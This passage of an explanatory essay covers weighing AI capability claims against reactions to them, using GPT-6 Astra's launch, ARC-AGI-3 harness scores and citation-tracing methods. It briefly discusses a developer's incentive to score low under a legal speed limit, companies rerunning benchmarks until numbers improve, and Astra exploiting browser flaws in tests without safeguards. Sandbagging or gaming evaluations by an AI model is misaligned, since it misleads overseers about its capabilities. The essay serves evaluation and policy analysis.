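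Both lists are better evidence about Anthropic's priorities than about Amodei's claim. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and lost sales, because it feared cyberattacks. It would have had the same reason to do so if AI had contributed nothing to its research. Its heavy spending on automating research is more relevant, since it would be unlikely to spend so much on something it thought was useless. In this respect, Calvin's accusation supports Amodei's claim better than Amodei's defence does. Anthropic slowing down alone would be the strongest signal. METR's data end in October, too soon after the essay to show whether it had, and Amodei has made the limits on pace depend on coordination.

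Opponents of the slowdown had interests too. The Indian Express names Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of these companies. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. None of these objections is an argument that research isn't accelerating, and Trump's remark about winning suggests he would have welcomed the news that it was.

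Endorsements within the industry can also spread for reputational reasons. Amodei said in his second essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. After a few recruits have done so, he wrote, other companies become much more interested in the practice. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worried that candidates might name the practice to show that they would fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it mattered. This would be a reputational cascade that was started deliberately, though quite possibly for a good cause.

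### A limit on speed

In his second essay, Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also asked for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a general pacing of the frontier, but still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

A legal speed limit would depend on measuring the disputed speedup. Anthropic's threshold shows some of the difficulty. METR's estimates for the same company and year ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, so a developer could be well under a limit of two by one method and well over it by another. Legislators would have to choose the tests, the starting period and the treatment of unreleased models before anybody saw the results. They would also need somebody other than the developer to run the tests, because a company facing a speed limit would have as much incentive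 to get a low score as a company selling shares has to get a high one.

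## How to separate the reaction from the evidence in a new case

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Headlines, objections and corrections followed within days. The procedure below is for claims like this one. The order matters because most steps use the results of earlier ones.

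1. Write the claim so that a test could fail it. If no result could count against the claim, every result will seem to support it.
2. List the evidence and the reactions in two dated columns. A reaction with no new evidence beside it probably repeats something older.
3. Trace each reaction to what the person reacting had seen. Ten reactions to one report are worth one report.
4. Note each person's private data, costs and interests. These help to show whether she would have reacted the same way if the claim were false.
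5. Mark precautions as precautions. An official can sensibly guard against a danger that she thinks unlikely.
6. Look for independent tests under the conditions in the claim. A test under other conditions answers another question.
7. Ask whether the reaction changed the thing measured. Money or attention may since have produced a different model, or a different test.
8. Update once for each independent source, by as much as that source's likelihood ratio allows.

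### A claim that could fail

Brockman's wording was hard to test. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, Sam Altman had called it "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Nobody can refute a feeling about a vague concept, so an outsider has to choose a definition to test the claim.

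OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation makes the ARC-AGI tests, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a different definition, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Three claims that could fail are then:

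- Astra, working unsupervised on a fair sample of paid tasks from most occupations, produces work that blind judges prefer to a professional's more than half the time.
- Astra can learn any skill that people can learn, with no more practice than they need.
- Astra solves nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3.

The last is much narrower than the other two, and most of the September headlines relied on it. For the claim about paid work, somebody also has to decide whether the sample includes physical jobs, most of which a program without a body would fail. It is best to decide that before seeing any results.

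The two columns for Astra look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | ARC Prize's scores with two harnesses; OpenAI's results on dozens of other tests | Brockman's briefing; headlines about the AGI era |
| 4 September | Archived copies of OpenAI's launch post, with different scores | Two Stanford researchers raise the possibility that OpenAI was looking for better numbers |
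| The first week | Further tests by the firm Artificial Analysis | Corrections to early reports |
| October | | Articles that collect the objections |

Nearly all measurements of Astra date from its first days. An October article that calls the model overrated may be right, but a reader who already knows the September results learns little from it.

### Tracing a claim through its citations

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, carried out an unusually thorough version of the third step in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He studied one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists thought that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 with statements about the belief. He copied out the statements and recorded which papers their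 authors cited in support, which gave him a network of 675 citations. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

Ten of the papers contained experimental data. Four supported the belief and six weakened or refuted it, but the four received 94% of the 214 citations to these papers. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Later authors rarely cited the critical results, though nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

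Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next. If a review article cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, forty new paths lead from those papers back to the experiments, without any new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supporting citations grew sevenfold, while supporting paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four review papers by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

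Some claims also became more certain as later papers cited them. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for that idea, nine led to papers that did not discuss it. Greenberg found the same distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used them to justify their funding requests.

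This shows that the specialists' confidence in the belief about β amyloid did not come from a fair reading of their own data, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. Greenberg's example may also be extreme. By his figures, each supporting paper received more than twenty times as many citations as each critical one. *Selective citation in scientific literature*, a study of research on the chemical bisphenol A, found that papers reporting harm were only 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that found none.

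Tracing a claim on a small scale takes only paper and a few hours. Choose one exact statement and collect about twenty articles that make it. For each article, copy out the sentence, write down the source its author gives, and draw an arrow to that source. Do the same for each source until you reach somebody who ran a test or saw an event, or until no further source is given. Then count the end points and compare the wording at the two ends of each chain. You need to open every source, partly because some citations now refer to works that don't exist, as *From existence checking to semantic auditing* warns.

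The last step is to search separately for tests that none of the twenty articles mentions. No arrow leads to these tests, and in Greenberg's network they included most of the independent evidence. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a small exercise of this kind, using the reference lists of 51 studies of a lung operation. An article that questioned the operation's value was cited only twice.

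### Where the articles about Astra lead

The method traces the coverage of Astra to few original sources. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* takes Brockman's words from Axios and The Verge, and Siegler takes them from The New Stack. All of these chains end at one press briefing, not at a test.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparison comes from the score table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. According to a footnote there, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings. Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced this and acknowledged that its own launch coverage had printed the comparison without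 the caveat. Reporters could have known this on the first day, because Buntz (2026) put both of Astra's results in a same-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

The sceptics' objections also trace back to a few sources. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* credits "many researchers" with the objection about the harness, but the scores behind it are ARC Prize's own. The objection that OpenAI kept changing its figures comes from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, and the objection that Astra is hardly better than Sol in general comes from Artificial Analysis. A reader who has seen a dozen sceptical articles has therefore seen about three pieces of evidence. Each deserves weight because they bear on different matters, but it shouldn't get more weight because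 several articles repeat it.

Some objections also lost accuracy as writers repeated them. OpenAI's embargoed draft gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and Live Science lists the later change to 99.9% as a discrepancy. ARC Prize reports both figures, 98.6% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at "high" effort. OpenAI probably replaced one real result with a better one, which fits its stated policy of reporting the best score at any effort level.

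### Private data, interests and precautions

Brockman had surely seen results that the public had not. But he was launching a product, and OpenAI may go public in 2027. He also risked little by making the statement. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI, but Siegler quotes Brockman as saying that the term no longer carried them. He might well have said the same about any strong new flagship model, so outsiders can learn little from his statement about the results he had seen.

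Critics often quoted ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI. The refusal is almost no evidence about Astra, because the foundation had announced when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it would have declined at any score. Its reason is still a good one, since ARC-AGI-3 consists of closed games with fixed rules and does not capture the complexity of the real world. Its praise is more informative, because nothing obliged it to call Astra a "noticeable step-function change". However, the foundation gets more attention when its test produces dramatic results.

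The changing figures are harder to interpret. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five sets of scores had changed on launch day. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and then went back to 4.2%. A rival's mathematics score dropped by almost ten points and partly recovered. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University told her that companies can rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve, a practice known in the industry as "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who leads research on such tests, was not surprised, because settings often change until the last hours before a launch. Some changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI has since restored the first figures for the hallucination rate and the mathematics score, which looks more like confusion than a plan, although a reporter was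 asking questions by then.

In August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release as a precaution after determining that the model's cyber capabilities *could* reach the level it calls Critical. By September, it stated that Astra met that threshold. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests without the usual safeguards, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended browsers. This result is evidence of cyber capability, though it comes from the company itself. Neither the August slowdown nor the September classification is evidence of general intelligence, because a system that could only break into computers would have received the same label.

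### Two scores on one day

In ARC-AGI-3 a player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. With the standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with both:

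| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

The two scores measure different things, and neither is the true one. The standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with Sol, and it shows that Astra is far better at this test. The adapter is the right choice for finding out whether a system built on Astra can solve the games. Live Science calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features available to any developer. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard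 harness, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If so, the 99.9% score is less specific to Astra than it seemed.

The choice of harness is most debatable when comparing the model with people. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and it is strange to take most of that memory away from a model being compared with them. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had established that median by testing about 500 members of the public.

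Move counts don't measure performance on paid work, for which the evidence is thinner. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, compared with 18.1% for Sol. That is a large gain, but without a human score it can't show that Astra outperforms people. GDPval, which covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations, would be the obvious test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted at the end of October that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for the model. Astra ranked clearly lower than Sol on a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science.

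Live Science also writes that Artificial Analysis's general index contradicts OpenAI's results, because Astra scored 61 on it, the same as Sol. But OpenAI included that index in its own launch post, with 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both sources report the same score for Astra but draw different amounts of attention to it.

Here, attention changed the benchmarks rather than the model. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its index a day later, so later models' scores on it aren't comparable with Astra's 61. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses and is working out what its next test should measure. Attention also has a slower effect that isn't visible in a single launch. It gives developers a strong reason to train models for the kinds of task in famous tests, so a high score on a famous test is weaker evidence of general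 ability than the same score on an obscure one.

Three independent sources remain for the final step: ARC Prize's runs, Artificial Analysis's tests and OpenAI's own measurements, which should count for less. Together they make the narrow claim about ARC-AGI-3 close to certain, provided the adapter is named, and they strongly support a big advance in learning unfamiliar games. The evidence for the claim about paid work is mixed, with a gain in office workflows and a fall on the workplace tests. A reader who thought that claim unlikely on 2 September should still think so, despite that week's headlines.

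### How a careful reader can still go wrong

The procedure can make people too suspicious. OpenAI profits from Astra, which is a reason to discount its statements, and its reporting in the first two days was untidy. But ARC Prize measured the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% itself, so neither is a reason to dismiss that result. Siegler is entitled to call AGI a marketing term, but that doesn't change the measurement. Security experts made the same complaint about Mythos Preview in April, and an independent government test then found a large advance.

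A related habit is to apply the fourth step only to opponents. Critics have products, grants and reputations too, and someone who has predicted failure for years will find it hard to admit being wrong. A reader can also be too harsh on a claim that rests on one source, because that source may be excellent.

*Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a mistaken claim is established in a field, authors keep citing it with approval after others have criticised it. A reader who corrected her view of the 7.8% comparison in September should expect to see that comparison again.

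The most damaging mistake is to treat the procedure as a reason to wait. Suppose the head of computing at a hospital reads that Astra can write attacks on well-defended software. She thinks there is perhaps a one in five chance that criminals will soon have such tools. Installing security updates within a week instead of a month would cost €50,000 a year, and a successful attack would cost €2 million. The faster updates pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a successful attack by at least 2.5 percentage points, and she can judge now whether they would. An independent test might take months, and the hospital would be exposed in the meantime.

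She ought to write down the belief and the action separately: "about one in five; updating weekly because it takes little effort". Then nobody can honestly cite the hospital's new policy as a sign that the danger is established. Writing down a date for reviewing the decision also helps. A measure she can't easily undo, such as taking patients' records offline for good, needs better evidence than one she can drop in the spring. Someone may also be quite sure that Astra is a great advance and still have no reason to change anything they do.

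### What institutions can do

Kuran and Sunstein did not expect individuals to resist cascades unaided, and proposed reforms to give officials time and better information:

- Outside scientists would review the evidence behind a regulation, anonymously if necessary, so that they need not fear the crowd.
- A committee in Congress would rank risks against one another.
- The White House office that reviews regulations would get more power, both to check the studies behind a scare and to raise dangers that the public was ignoring.
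- A public website would set out what scientists know about each risk, in layers from simple to technical, with the arguments of both sides.
- Courts would strike down measures that plainly do more harm than good.

Kuran and Sunstein were more hesitant about product defamation laws, which twelve American states had passed, mainly to protect perishable foods. Texas beef producers had sued the television host Oprah Winfrey and lost. Kuran and Sunstein thought that such laws, if limited to deliberate falsehoods, were at least as likely to do good as harm, but admitted that the laws could deter people from reporting real hazards. For AI, that risk seems decisive, because developers hold most of the data and a researcher who reports a dangerous flaw often can't prove it alone. The laws also wouldn't stop a company from exaggerating the power of its own product.

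Some versions of these safeguards existed for AI in late 2026, along with others that address capability claims more directly.

| Safeguard | What existed in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Review before officials act | Formal review among US agencies | The Commerce Department did not use it for the June controls on Fable 5 |
| A public site on disputed risks | Score tables from ARC Prize and Epoch AI | They cover test scores, not questions such as biological uplift |
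| Independent evaluators with early access | Government institutes in Britain and the US; METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic; pledges of lasting access by Anthropic and OpenAI | Access depends on the developer's consent |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Developers' own safety rules, such as OpenAI's Critical level | The developer writes the rule and judges whether it has crossed it |
| Published evidence behind official action | Detailed evaluations of DeepSeek's models by the US government | No published tests behind the Fable 5 controls |

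Early access is the most developed of these, but it still depends on goodwill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the American review Brockman referred to is voluntary and, by its own terms, has no power to clear a model for release, and that Europe has no pre-release check. A report that the government reviewed a model therefore doesn't mean the government approved it. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot from inside a company, but also that the company can then remove much of it from the public version.

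Fixing a threshold in advance takes little effort and prevents many arguments. ARC Prize could not be accused of changing its standard in September, because it had said what a perfect score would mean before anyone achieved one. OpenAI has had its Charter definition for years but has never attached a test to it, so Brockman could let users decide whether Astra qualified. Companies could also commit in advance to the harness and reasoning effort they will report. Chen suggested to Forlini that they should at least state what changed whenever they revise a score. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI had not even published the number of questions in its hallucination test. With 500 questions, the difference between 4.2% and 2% is 11 errors, which chance could just about produce. With 5,000, it is 110 errors, which would mean that something about the test or the model had really changed.

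The least developed safeguard is publishing the evidence behind an official action. Governments publish evaluations when nothing immediate depends on them, but tend not to when they act in a hurry. An agency could protect its methods and still state who ran the tests, which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and how often the model succeeded. It could also state which result would have led it not to act.
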